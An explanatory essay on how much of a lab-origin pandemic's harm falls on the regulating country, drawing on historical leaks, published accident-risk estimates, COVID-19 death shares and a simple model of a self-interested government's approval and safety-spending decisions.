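# Why pandemic risk is only partly external to the regulating country

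## The argument and its premises

A pandemic that began with a laboratory accident would harm people in nearly every country, including the one that regulates the laboratory's safety. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people whom the decision-maker does not take into account, and the danger a laboratory creates for the public is an example. One line of argument holds that this danger is only partly an externality for the regulating country, because its own population would fall ill too. On this view, a self-interested government would have its own reason to prevent the accident and would neglect only the harm done abroad.

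The 1977 influenza outbreak shows how such harm spreads. An H1N1 virus that had died out among humans reappeared in northeast China that May and soon afterwards in the eastern Soviet Union. Its genes closely matched those of strains from 1949 and 1950, as if it had been frozen since then. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, attribute the outbreak to an accidental release, and think it plausible that a Chinese or Russian vaccine facility had thawed and grown an old strain. Chinese and Soviet virologists rejected that explanation at the time, and it became widely accepted only around 2009. The virus spread quickly from China, Hong Kong and the Soviet Union to the rest of the world. It caused mild illness in people under 21, and most of the excess deaths were among older people. Estimates of the global toll vary widely.

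Whether a harm counts as an externality depends on whose decision is in question. Almost all of the harm from the pandemic was external to the laboratory, wherever it was, because its managers bore little beyond the risk to their own staff. The harm was only partly external to the government regulating the laboratory, because its own citizens were among the first to catch the virus and people in other countries caught it later. None of the harm was external to the world as a whole, which included everyone who fell ill.

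Whether harm is external to a country also depends on how far the hazard reaches. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk after workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and most of the patients whom Dhawan and colleagues describe lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant. The harm was external to the facility because it fell on neighbours who had no part in the mistake, but it was internal to the country because those neighbours were Soviet citizens.

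Pollution in a river that crosses a border is close to the opposite case, because most of the people it harms live under another government. *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers (2001)* compared pollution at monitoring stations on international and domestic rivers. The results suggest that free riding, in which a country takes the benefit and leaves the harm to others, may substantially increase pollution in international rivers, though the estimates depend on how the comparison accounts for differences between countries. Olmstead and Sigman (2015) found a similar pattern in dams, which are more common in parts of river basins upstream of a foreign country. They say this supports the view that governments give less weight to harm in downstream countries than to harm in their own.

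A pandemic harms both fellow citizens, as the Sverdlovsk leak did, and foreigners, as the river pollution did. A government can spare its own people from river pollution by moving a factory to the downstream end of its territory, where it harms the neighbours instead. It cannot divert a contagious virus in this way. A filter that keeps the virus inside the building protects everyone, so whatever the government does to protect its own population also protects foreigners.

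### Enhanced-pathogen research

Few laboratory accidents come close to causing a pandemic. US facilities sent 639 reports of releases to the Centers for Disease Control between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 of these involved an infection, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, and none of the 11 people died or infected anyone else. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* gives a wider count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, most of them caused by staff making procedural errors. They include escapes of the SARS virus in Singapore, Taiwan and China. Dhawan and colleagues list 70 reported leaks since 1901, of which 56 led to cases in the community. Because their list includes only known escapes, it cannot be used to estimate how often accidents spread.

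The argument about pandemic risk mainly concerns a narrow class of work called enhanced-pathogen research, which could make a microbe more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, explains that scientists do this research to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare other countermeasures. The controversy dates from 2012, when research groups published experiments that had produced strains of H5N1 avian influenza able to spread through the air between mammals. Defenders expected the work to improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident or misuse of the results could start the pandemic it was supposed to prevent. In 2014 the US government paused its funding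 for such experiments and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which quantified the risk of an accident but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

American policy has since become much stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of several listed enhancements, and that could have serious consequences for society. Projects that only might meet this definition can receive federal money after an independent body reviews them. The ban does not cover research without federal money, and officials acknowledge that extending it to such research would take new legislation.

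The officials who wrote the policy described the danger as one to Americans. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the executive order behind the policy, likewise warns of widespread mortality, an impaired public health system and "disrupted American livelihoods". According to CIDRAP, the American Society for Microbiology also cited domestic effects in objecting to the ban, which it expects to weaken the nation's ability to respond to outbreaks.

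### Two ways to make laboratories pay

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, treat the risk from such experiments as a cost that researchers impose on the public. Grant reviewers weigh a project's scientific promise mainly against the funding requested. If an accident follows, the harm falls on laboratory workers and "members of the public in any country". The paper gives the example of Pirbright in England, where poorly maintained drainage led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among livestock in 2007. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Economic theory predicts that people who decide on a risk without bearing it will take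 more risk than is best for society.

Existing safety rules do little to correct this. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie observed in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (2016), an earlier version of the proposal, that in many countries these rules aim mainly to protect laboratory workers. That made sense when most infections stopped with the worker, but most of the danger from a potential pandemic pathogen lies in the small chance of a catastrophe outside the laboratory.

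They propose adding a project's expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do) to the price of the grant. Reviewers could then judge the science as they do now, but weigh it against the project's full cost to society.

One option is compulsory insurance. The law would make a laboratory liable for the damage from an accident even if nobody had been negligent, and would require it to buy cover. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they would have a motive to estimate it well, and a laboratory with safer equipment could earn a lower premium. Liability without insurance would be a weaker incentive, because a university cannot pay out more than it owns and so has little financial reason to distinguish between a large disaster and a far larger one. The United States took a comparable approach to nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The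 approach is harder to apply to pandemics, since one that killed hundreds of millions of people would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Farquhar and colleagues accept that liability would need a cap, which would leave the state or the public to bear the worst part of the risk.

The alternative is a charge paid in advance. A body commissioned by the state would estimate the risk and value the expected deaths using the value of a statistical life, the sum a government uses to value preventing one expected death among its citizens. If a project had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that would kill ten million people, the expected toll would be ten deaths, and at $10 million per death the charge would be $100 million. A charge works even where no court could trace a disaster to its source, for instance when a terrorist has used published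 results. But the assessors would have no profit motive to get the figure right, interested parties might pressure them, and some research might move to countries that charged nothing.

Either scheme would raise the cost of research, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments could increase science budgets to compensate. They think the public already pays through an unstated guarantee to cover the damage. They also warn against a price that rises whenever a laboratory reports an accident, because laboratories would then report fewer accidents.

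Both schemes correct the laboratory's incentives but not the nation's. Someone must still decide whose deaths to count. If the authority in the example counted only its own citizens, and they made up one in twenty of the dead, the charge would fall from $100 million to $5 million. The 2016 paper raised but did not settle the related question of whether the money should stay in the country that collects it or go to an international pool, given that the risks are global.

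### Safety as a global public good

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie discussed the national level in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), written with three colleagues. *Existential Risk* defines its subject as the risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. It calls reducing this risk a global public good, because every country benefits whichever country pays. A country that acts bears the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it has a strong incentive to leave the work to others, and the world ends up with too little protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2013 article supplied the report's definition of existential risk, had also described reducing it as a global public good.

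They do not regard the problem as hopeless. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came into force in 1989, and nearly all states have ratified it although no central body enforces it. They add that many existential risks may be harder to manage. They also identify a second group of outsiders, future generations, who would gain most from safety today but have no vote. A pandemic is therefore fully internal to the world only to the extent that it harms people now alive. One that ended civilisation would also harm future people, and no present government, national or global, has to answer for that harm.

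The public-good view and the argument that pandemic risk is only partly external both assume that governments care less about foreigners than about their own citizens, but they differ on what a country's benefit from safety should be compared with. The Global Priorities Project compares it with the world's benefit and finds it small. In the opposing argument, the relevant comparison is with the cost of precautions, and a small fraction of an enormous harm may still be far larger than the cost of a safer laboratory. Both can be right, because a country may have ample reason to regulate strictly and still regulate less than the world would want.

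The claim that a country bears the full burden of safety is also only partly true of laboratories. Much of the harm from a research ban is the loss of discoveries that would have benefited foreigners too. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note, research has external benefits as well as external risks.

### The premises

The argument has three steps:

1. A substantial part of the harm from a pandemic would fall on the regulating country's own population.
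2. The government of that country gives harm at home its full weight, meaning as much as its expected size warrants.
3. The government therefore underweights only the foreign share of the harm, the part that falls on other countries.

The premise about governments is enough on its own to imply the conclusion, but how reassuring the conclusion is depends on the premise about where the harm falls. If only one per cent of the harm fell at home, a government could take that share fully into account and still ignore the other ninety-nine per cent.

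The premise about governments is easier to doubt, because a state is not a single decision-maker. Farquhar and colleagues point out that research funders choose which risks to take, while disaster-response agencies, which have no say in the choice, pay when something goes wrong. Harm can therefore fall entirely within a country's borders and still be external to the office that approves the experiment.

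Some writers draw a stronger conclusion, that harm at home is reason enough for strict oversight. Shulman and Thornley make the fullest case for a claim of this kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which covers nuclear war and AI disasters as well as pandemics. They argue that the US government should spend much more on prevention even if it counts only the benefits to Americans alive today. But on their cautious assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over ten years would be too expensive for the United States alone, though worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill.

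Shulman and Thornley's conclusion fits badly with the premise that governments give harm at home its full weight. A government that did so would already be paying for the measures they recommend, yet they find that the United States is "seriously underspending". Their claim is about what self-interest would justify, whereas the three-step argument depends on what governments actually do.

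## How much of a pandemic's harm falls at home

The argument's premise about where the harm falls depends on the domestic share of harm, h, which is the fraction of a pandemic's worldwide harm that falls on the regulating country's population. The simplest estimate assumes that a pandemic would be equally dangerous to everyone, so h equals the country's share of world population. On United Nations figures for 2025, h would be about 17 per cent for China, 4.2 per cent for the United States, 0.8 per cent for the United Kingdom and 0.2 per cent for the Netherlands.

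To estimate the danger to Americans, Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone faces the same risk. They put the chance that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI will kill at least five billion people in the next decade at about 1.85 per cent. The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine. Under the equal-risk assumption, each US citizen has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one.

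Measured by population, most of the harm would fall abroad whichever country regulated the laboratory. The share falling abroad would be more than four-fifths for China and about 96 per cent for the United States. The domestic share is therefore "substantial" only relative to the cost of precautions.

### The record of COVID-19

COVID-19 harmed some countries more than others relative to their populations, and the American share of the harm depends heavily on how deaths are counted. By the end of 2021 governments had reported about 5.4 million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), roughly 15 per cent of them in the United States. The American share is much lower for excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that past trends would predict. The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, with about 930,000, or 6 per cent, in the United States. The Institute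 for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington estimated 18.2 million worldwide and 1.1 million in the United States for the same two years, also 6 per cent.

Economic losses give a higher share. In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of the pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, about 90 per cent of a year's national output. Lost output made up $7.6 trillion of that total. The rest was the value they placed on early deaths, lasting illness and poorer mental health. In the same month the International Monetary Fund, which did not count those health losses, expected the world to lose $28 trillion of output between 2020 and 2025. The American loss of output is about 27 per cent of the Fund's figure, though the American estimate covers a longer period.

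Reported deaths overstate the American share of pandemic deaths because the United States tested widely and certified most of its deaths, while many poorer countries did neither. India had reported about 480,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, but the WHO estimated that the country had 4.7 million excess deaths, a figure the Indian government disputed. Excess deaths include people who died of COVID-19 without being tested and people who died because hospitals were full, but statisticians have to model them for countries that do not register deaths reliably. Lost output rises with income, so a rich country's share of it exceeds its share of deaths.

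Valuing deaths in money would also raise h for rich countries such as the United States if the world total used each country's own values. Cutler and Summers counted each American death at $7 million, and poorer countries generally use much lower values, so an American death would count for more than an Indian one. A count of excess deaths gives everyone equal weight, so 6 per cent is the fairest single figure for the American share of the deaths.

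### What raises or lowers the share

A country's share of the deaths is its share of world population multiplied by its death rate relative to the world average:

h = (home population ÷ world population) × (death rate at home ÷ world death rate)

The WHO estimates that the American death rate in 2020 and 2021 was about one and a half times the world's, so the United States had 4.2 per cent of the world's population and 6 per cent of the deaths. By the same formula, one country would suffer most of the deaths in a global pandemic only if its death rate were far higher than everyone else's. For Americans to make up half of the dead, their rate would have to be about 23 times that of everyone else. For the Dutch, it would have to be about 450 times as high.

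Age is one reason death rates differ. The risk of dying from COVID-19 rose steeply with age, and rich countries have older populations. The 1918 influenza killed unusually many adults between 20 and 40, and a virus with that pattern would shift the harm towards countries with younger populations.

Medical care tends to lower rich countries' share of a pandemic's harm. The United States and the United Kingdom began vaccinating against COVID-19 in December 2020, and a year later fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) summarises a 2014 symposium where Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin discussed who bears the risks of this research and who benefits. She said that the pandemic risks affect everybody, but the benefits go disproportionately to people who are better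 off or live in wealthier countries, because they often have better access to health care. The same access would protect them if the research caused a pandemic.

How much a rich country's drugs and vaccines protect it depends on the microbe. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarised the Gryphon Scientific study, which found that resistance to antiviral drugs would raise the toll of seasonal or pandemic influenza only in rich countries with large stockpiles of the drugs. For seasonal strains, the ability to evade vaccines would also do extra harm only in high-income countries. An enhanced strain could therefore raise a rich country's share of the harm by removing a protection that poor countries never had.

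Islands can lower their share of the harm by closing their borders. New Zealand shut out most foreigners in March 2020 and did not fully reopen until the middle of 2022, after most of its adults had been vaccinated. The WHO estimated that fewer people died there in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in two normal years. But closing the border would do much less for a country if the virus leaked from one of its own laboratories, because the outbreak would begin inside the country.

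The country with the leak would also face the virus before anyone knew how to treat it. That disadvantage need not last. China had the first known outbreak of COVID-19 but suppressed the virus so thoroughly that the WHO found no excess deaths there for 2020 and 2021 combined. A 2023 study by Hong Xiao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in the two months after China lifted its restrictions in December 2022. China's share of the harm was close to zero for two years and then rose sharply, so h also depends on the period measured.

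### Share and severity

In theory, h can range from 0 to 1. An imaginary country that could seal its border perfectly might have either value. If it shut out a virus that had already escaped abroad from its laboratory, h would be 0, and the harm would be as external as pollution in a river that flows into a neighbouring state. If it closed the border while the virus was still inside, h would be 1. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk also had an h of 1. For a country that contained the whole world's population, h would always be 1 because there would be no foreigners.

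The share h can be high even when the total harm is small. An outbreak that infects three laboratory workers and dies out has an h of 1, while a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions may have an h of 0.002 for the country where it began. According to Casagrande, only a small minority of laboratory accidents with the most contagious influenza viruses would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Most accidents would therefore harm only the country where they happened, but nearly all the expected harm comes from the rare ones that would spread worldwide.

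Severity is the fraction of a country's own people who die. Suppose a pandemic killed 5 per cent of the population everywhere. The Netherlands would suffer only 0.2 per cent of the world's deaths, yet it would lose about 900,000 of its 18 million people. The United States would lose about 17 million. The American share of the harm would be about twenty times the Dutch share, but an average citizen of either country would face the same risk. A country's share of the harm therefore determines how much of it a purely self-interested government would ignore, but how badly its own citizens would suffer depends on severity.

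### Expected deaths from a year of laboratory work

Multiplying h by a published estimate of accident risk gives a country's own expected deaths. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) provides one such estimate, for experiments that make avian influenza transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who supported that year's American funding pause, offered the estimate to illustrate how an official assessment might proceed.

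US facilities reported 11 infections among laboratory staff between 2004 and 2010, four of them at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Those four occurred over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), which gives a risk of at least 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. In models of how influenza spreads, one infected worker has a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives an estimated pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year.

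Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected would die, the higher figure being close to the recorded fatality rate of H5N1 in humans. In a world of seven billion people, that would mean between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (The article originally printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, and an erratum corrected the totals.) Multiplying the corrected totals by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected toll of about 1,700 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

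If h equals population share, the expected deaths at home are as follows:

| Regulating country | Share of world population | Expected deaths at home per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.2% | 290 to 270,000 |
| United States | 4.2% | 70 to 67,000 |
| United Kingdom | 0.84% | 14 to 13,000 |
| Netherlands | 0.22% | 4 to 3,500 |

Using the 6 per cent from COVID-19 instead would raise the American range to between 100 and 96,000. These figures are averages that reflect a very small chance of an enormous death toll, and in almost every year nobody outside the laboratory would die. At the upper end, the pandemic would kill 23 per cent of people in every country, including about four million in the Netherlands.

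The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how deadly a new strain would be, and the assumed fatality rates differ by a factor of 60. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave reasons why the true risk might lie outside the range. It could be lower because many of the laboratories doing this work have better containment than level 3 requires, and because a strain that spreads among laboratory animals may not spread among humans. It could be higher because their count of laboratory-years included facilities at other safety levels, which understates the infection rate, and because some countries that might take up the work have less stringent standards than the United States.

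### The dispute over accident risk

A different estimate of accident risk would change the expected harm at home and abroad in the same proportion, leaving h unchanged. But a lower estimate could make the expected harm at home too small to matter. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier calculated a far lower risk for his own laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, which had made H5N1 transmissible between ferrets.

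None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, so Fouchier started from a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 years of individual access to such laboratories. He assumed that airtight cabinets, experienced staff and a rule that people handle animals in pairs made his facility at least ten times safer. In his calculation, vaccinating the workers removed 65 per cent of the remaining risk, and prompt antiviral treatment removed 80 per cent of what was left. With ten people having access, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

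He then reduced the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on, starting from the same 5 to 60 per cent. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated person should shed less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would leave the worker with at most one contact outside the laboratory instead of about a hundred, and by two because a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less easily among humans. He concluded that a worker would become infected and pass the virus on far less often than once in 33 billion years. He also considered the assumed death tolls unrealistic, and pointed out that natural influenza pandemics had arrived about every 30 years over the past century.

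Even if such an escape killed 1.6 billion people, one every 33 billion years would average only 0.05 deaths a year worldwide, or one Dutch death in roughly 9,000 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's yearly probability of a pandemic is about 40 million times Fouchier's, because they put the chance of infection about 2,000 times higher and the chance of spread 20,000 times higher. The choice of h matters little by comparison, since even the population shares of China and the Netherlands differ only by a factor of about 80.

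Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to nearly every step:

- **Infection rate.** Fouchier left bacterial infections out of his count but kept the years of work in bacterial laboratories. And when nobody has observed an event, the usual upper limit on its rate is three divided by the years of observation, so Fouchier's limit of one was too low.
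- **Vaccines and drugs.** Many of the laboratories in the records already vaccinated or treated their staff, so reducing the recorded rate for these measures counts the same protection twice.
- **Spread.** Vaccination and treatment would probably make a worker five to eight times less infectious, well short of a hundred times, and only if someone noticed the infection quickly and the drugs worked against the new strain.
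- **Unsupported numbers.** Fouchier had no data behind the factor of ten for better facilities or the factor of 100 for quarantine.

They also described three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control in which staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed that it was harmless or did not contain a dangerous virus. This put people at risk in other laboratories, where the original laboratory's precautions did not protect them.

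These incidents show a weakness in Fouchier's method. He multiplied the effects of the safeguards as if they were independent, but an unnoticed infection defeats both treatment and quarantine. If one infection in a hundred went unnoticed, those two safeguards together could reduce the chance of spread by little more than a factor of 100, but Fouchier assumed a factor of 10,000 for reduced shedding and quarantine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) treats every undetected infection as a release into the community, because the worker goes home at the end of the day.

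The reply does not establish the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's own range, which requires a strain that spreads like pandemic influenza and kills 60 per cent of the people it infects. None of the six ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, although a sample that small is compatible with a fatality rate of up to 46 per cent. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that if results in ferrets are a poor guide to humans, the work is both less dangerous and less useful for predicting pandemics.

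### The Gryphon Scientific assessment

Gryphon Scientific's study mostly compared risks instead of measuring them, so it did not settle the dispute. It concluded that a strain that spread as easily as pandemic influenza and killed at least 5 per cent of the people who caught it would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. According to Casagrande, any other combination of traits would pose less total risk than the natural 1918 virus.

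Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explained that their firm could not give an absolute figure because too much information was missing. Human error was the largest source of risk. In their model, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as an exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one source measuring human error in biological laboratories, so they had to borrow rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents, and the number of high-containment laboratories in the country was unknown.

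The draft of the study did include a rough estimate of absolute risk. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years. It calculated that if three had gone unnoticed, accidents across all these laboratories might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, objected that such long intervals can make work look safe even though a pandemic's consequences would be enormous.

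Klotz used Gryphon's numbers to estimate the expected deaths from research on transmissible avian influenza. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15 per cent, which he multiplied by 0.03 to allow for the stricter precautions of a laboratory that handles the SARS virus. He then applied Gryphon's 0.4 per cent chance that an infection would cause a pandemic. If a quarter of the world caught the virus and 5 per cent of those infected died, a pandemic would kill about 90 million people, so the expected toll would be 16.4 deaths per laboratory-year. About 0.7 of these would be American and 0.04 Dutch.

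Klotz's estimate is about a hundredth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, even though he assumed a deadlier virus than they did at the low end of their range. His estimate is lower because his calculation uses a chance of a worker becoming infected that is about 44 times lower, and a chance of the infection spreading worldwide that is at least 12 times lower. Klotz doubted the figure for spread, arguing that Gryphon had added an unnecessary step by requiring a local outbreak before a pandemic. Without that step, he argued, the expected toll would be 50 times higher, or 820 deaths per laboratory-year.

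More recent forecasts tend to cover engineered pandemics of any origin, including deliberate attacks, so they cannot show which estimate of accident risk is right. Shulman and Thornley cite forecasters on the website Metaculus, who gave a 33 per cent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within five years at some point before 2100. The forecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause such a fall at 23 per cent, which implies an overall probability of 7.6 per cent. Past accident rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. Farquhar and colleagues observe that laboratory equipment and safety standards have improved in recent decades, but that new laboratories are opening under regulators with less of a track record in biosafety.

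## What a government that counts only its own harm would do

According to the three-step argument, a government underweights only the foreign share of a pandemic's harm. To see how much that omission matters, suppose a government counts the expected harm to its own population in full and ignores harm abroad. Few real governments are that careful about harm at home or that indifferent to harm abroad, but the second assumption is close to how national bodies work. The Center for Global Development points out that health ministries exist to serve the people of their own country, so the effects of their decisions on people elsewhere are an externality. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes a similar complaint in a 2004 report to the UN Secretary-General, that rich countries seemed to notice global health problems only when those problems threatened them directly.

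A government that counts only its own harm has to decide which projects to permit and how much to spend on making them safe. The shares, costs and probabilities in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named estimate.

### Which projects to permit

Let G be the value of a project's gains to the whole world, and let H be its expected harm to the whole world, both in money. An authority acting for everyone would approve the project if

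G > H

The government counts only its own country's part of each. The country receives a fraction b of the gains (the domestic share of gains) and suffers a fraction h of the harm, so the government approves if

bG > hH, which is the same as H < (b/h) × G

If b equals h, the two rules agree. A government whose country had 4 per cent of the gains and 4 per cent of the harm would approve exactly the projects that benefit the world. It would ignore 96 per cent of both the gains and the harm, and the two omissions would cancel out.

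A country that receives a larger share of a project's gains than of its harm will be too lenient. If it receives 50 per cent of the gains (b) and bears 4 per cent of the harm (h), its government will approve projects whose expected harm is up to 12.5 times their gain (b/h). Suppose a project has gains of $100 million and expected harm of $1 billion. The government would approve it because the country would gain $50 million and bear only $40 million of the expected harm. The rest of the world would gain $50 million and bear the other $960 million.

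When b is below h, the government is too strict. If the United States received 4.2 per cent of a project's gains, equal to its share of world population, and bore 6 per cent of the harm, equal to its share of COVID-19 excess deaths, b/h would be 0.7. The government would then refuse every project whose harm exceeded 70 per cent of its gain, including some that would leave the world better off.

The three-step argument leaves out foreign gains, which a government that looks only at home underweights just as it does foreign harm. These two errors push its decisions in opposite directions, so h alone is not enough to tell whether it permits too much. A small country with an h of 0.2 per cent will judge correctly if it also receives 0.2 per cent of the gains, while a huge one with an h of 50 per cent will be too lenient if it keeps all of them.

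Klotz estimates 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year. At $10 million per death, the expected harm is $164 million a year, of which about $7 million would fall on Americans if h, the American share of the harm, equals the American share of world population. An authority acting for the world would require the laboratory to produce gains of more than $164 million a year. An American government that counted only American harm and expected half of the gains to stay at home would require worldwide gains of only about $14 million. Where the gains are lives saved, valuing American lives more highly than others would raise both h and b, the American share of the gains, so the ratio of h to b would change much less than either share.

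### Who gains from pathogen research

Nobody has measured b for enhanced-pathogen research, and Farquhar and colleagues explain why it would be hard. Assessors can list the events that must happen before a laboratory accident becomes a pandemic and estimate the probability of each, but they cannot list the possible results of research that hasn't been done yet. Critics faulted the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus because its promised future benefits were vague, but the scientists who did it later suggested that it had helped the world manage the 2009 influenza pandemic.

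Of the gains from this research, published knowledge crosses borders most freely, because a scientist in any country can read a paper. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reviewed publications, most from 2019 to 2024, on this research and its results. It found general acceptance that the work had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. Seven of the eight experts the auditors interviewed agreed, though one of the seven called the advances only incremental. Two of the publications singled out the 2012 experiments on H5N1, which indicated what kinds of mutation might let the virus spread through the air in nature. Any country that monitors bird flu could use that information.

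The research's contribution to vaccines and treatments is more contentious. Four of GAO's experts thought it had helped to produce them, and four did not. One of the doubters said that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a dangerous mutation identified in a laboratory will ever appear outside it. If the doubters are right, most of the gain is knowledge, and most of that is open to everyone. But if the research does help to produce vaccines and drugs, wealthy countries tend to receive those first, so b would be well above a rich funding country's share of world population.

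Publication records suggest that scientists produce much of the knowledge jointly. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) used a machine-learning classifier to find about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022 in which scientists had made a pathogen more or less able to cause disease. Researchers at American institutions contributed to about 53 per cent of the papers, and those at Chinese institutions to about 21 per cent. About two-thirds of the papers came from more than one institution, and American scientists' most frequent foreign partners were Chinese.

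About 24 per cent of the papers dealt directly with vaccines. The figure was 35 per cent for papers that only weakened a pathogen and 13 per cent for those that only enhanced one, so a ban confined to enhancement would hinder less vaccine research than the overall figure suggests. The count covers every kind of pathogen, most of them much less dangerous than the ones in dispute. It also misses unpublished work, and Schuerger and colleagues note that companies may withhold their findings to protect intellectual property. A company that does so keeps more of the gain for itself, which raises its home country's b.

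Economic and military gains are the most likely to stay within the regulating country. The Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) lists health, economic and security benefits from American leadership in the life sciences. It puts the bioeconomy, meaning industries based on biology, at 5 per cent of US national output, and mentions the use of biology to make critical inputs for military equipment. These benefits come from the life sciences as a whole, of which enhanced-pathogen research is a tiny part, but the defence argument applies to that research too. In December 2024 the American Society for Microbiology and partner organisations opposed a blanket ban on gain-of-function research. They warned that without such research the military might lack the studies it needs to deal with its vulnerabilities to biological warfare.

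If all the gains from a defence project stay at home, b is 100 per cent. With h at 4 per cent, the government would approve the project even if its expected harm were nearly 25 times its gain. Under the US Government's 2026 policy, independent reviewers normally have 90 days to assess research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, but officials can ask for a decision within 30 days if the work is critical to national security and its potential benefits exceed its risks. A quicker review is not necessarily weaker, but a self-interested government's judgement would be least reliable, from the world's point of view, on this kind of project.

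The approval rule is therefore more worrying for secret military and commercial work than for the published academic experiments that started the controversy. For open science, b may be close to h, so a government that ignored foreigners altogether might still make roughly the right decision.

### How much to spend on safety

After approving a project, a government has to choose how much safety to pay for. In this choice, foreign gains no longer offset foreign harm, because the country alone pays for precautions that protect everyone.

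From this point on, H stands for the harm that a pandemic would do if it happened, instead of its expected harm. Let p0 be the probability of a pandemic without special precautions and x the amount spent on them. Suppose that each extra dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains:

risk = p0 × e^(−kx)

The constant e is about 2.718, and k measures how effective the spending is. Every time spending rises by 1/k, the risk falls by a factor of e. The world's total cost is the spending plus the expected harm that remains:

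total cost = x + p0 × e^(−kx) × H

It is worth spending more as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. That dollar lowers the risk by k × risk, and so lowers the expected harm by k × risk × H. The best place to stop is where this equals one dollar, which gives the residual risk that is best for the world:

residual risk = 1/(kH)

A government that counts only harm at home makes the same calculation with hH in place of H, and stops at

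residual risk = 1/(khH)

The government therefore leaves 1/h times as much risk as the world would want, which is 25 times as much if h is 4 per cent and 500 times as much if h is 0.2 per cent. This multiple does not depend on how severe the pandemic is or how well the precautions work, provided that the government finds it worth spending anything on them.

Suppose a pandemic would do $100 trillion of harm, the value of ten million deaths at $10 million each. Suppose also that the starting risk is 1 per cent and that each $100 million of spending cuts the risk by a factor of e.

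| Harm that the decision-maker counts | Spending | Residual risk | Expected harm worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 100 | $1 trillion |
| 0.2% of the total | $300 million | 1 in 2,000 | $50 billion |
| 4% of the total | $599 million | 1 in 40,000 | $2.5 billion |
| All of it | $921 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million |

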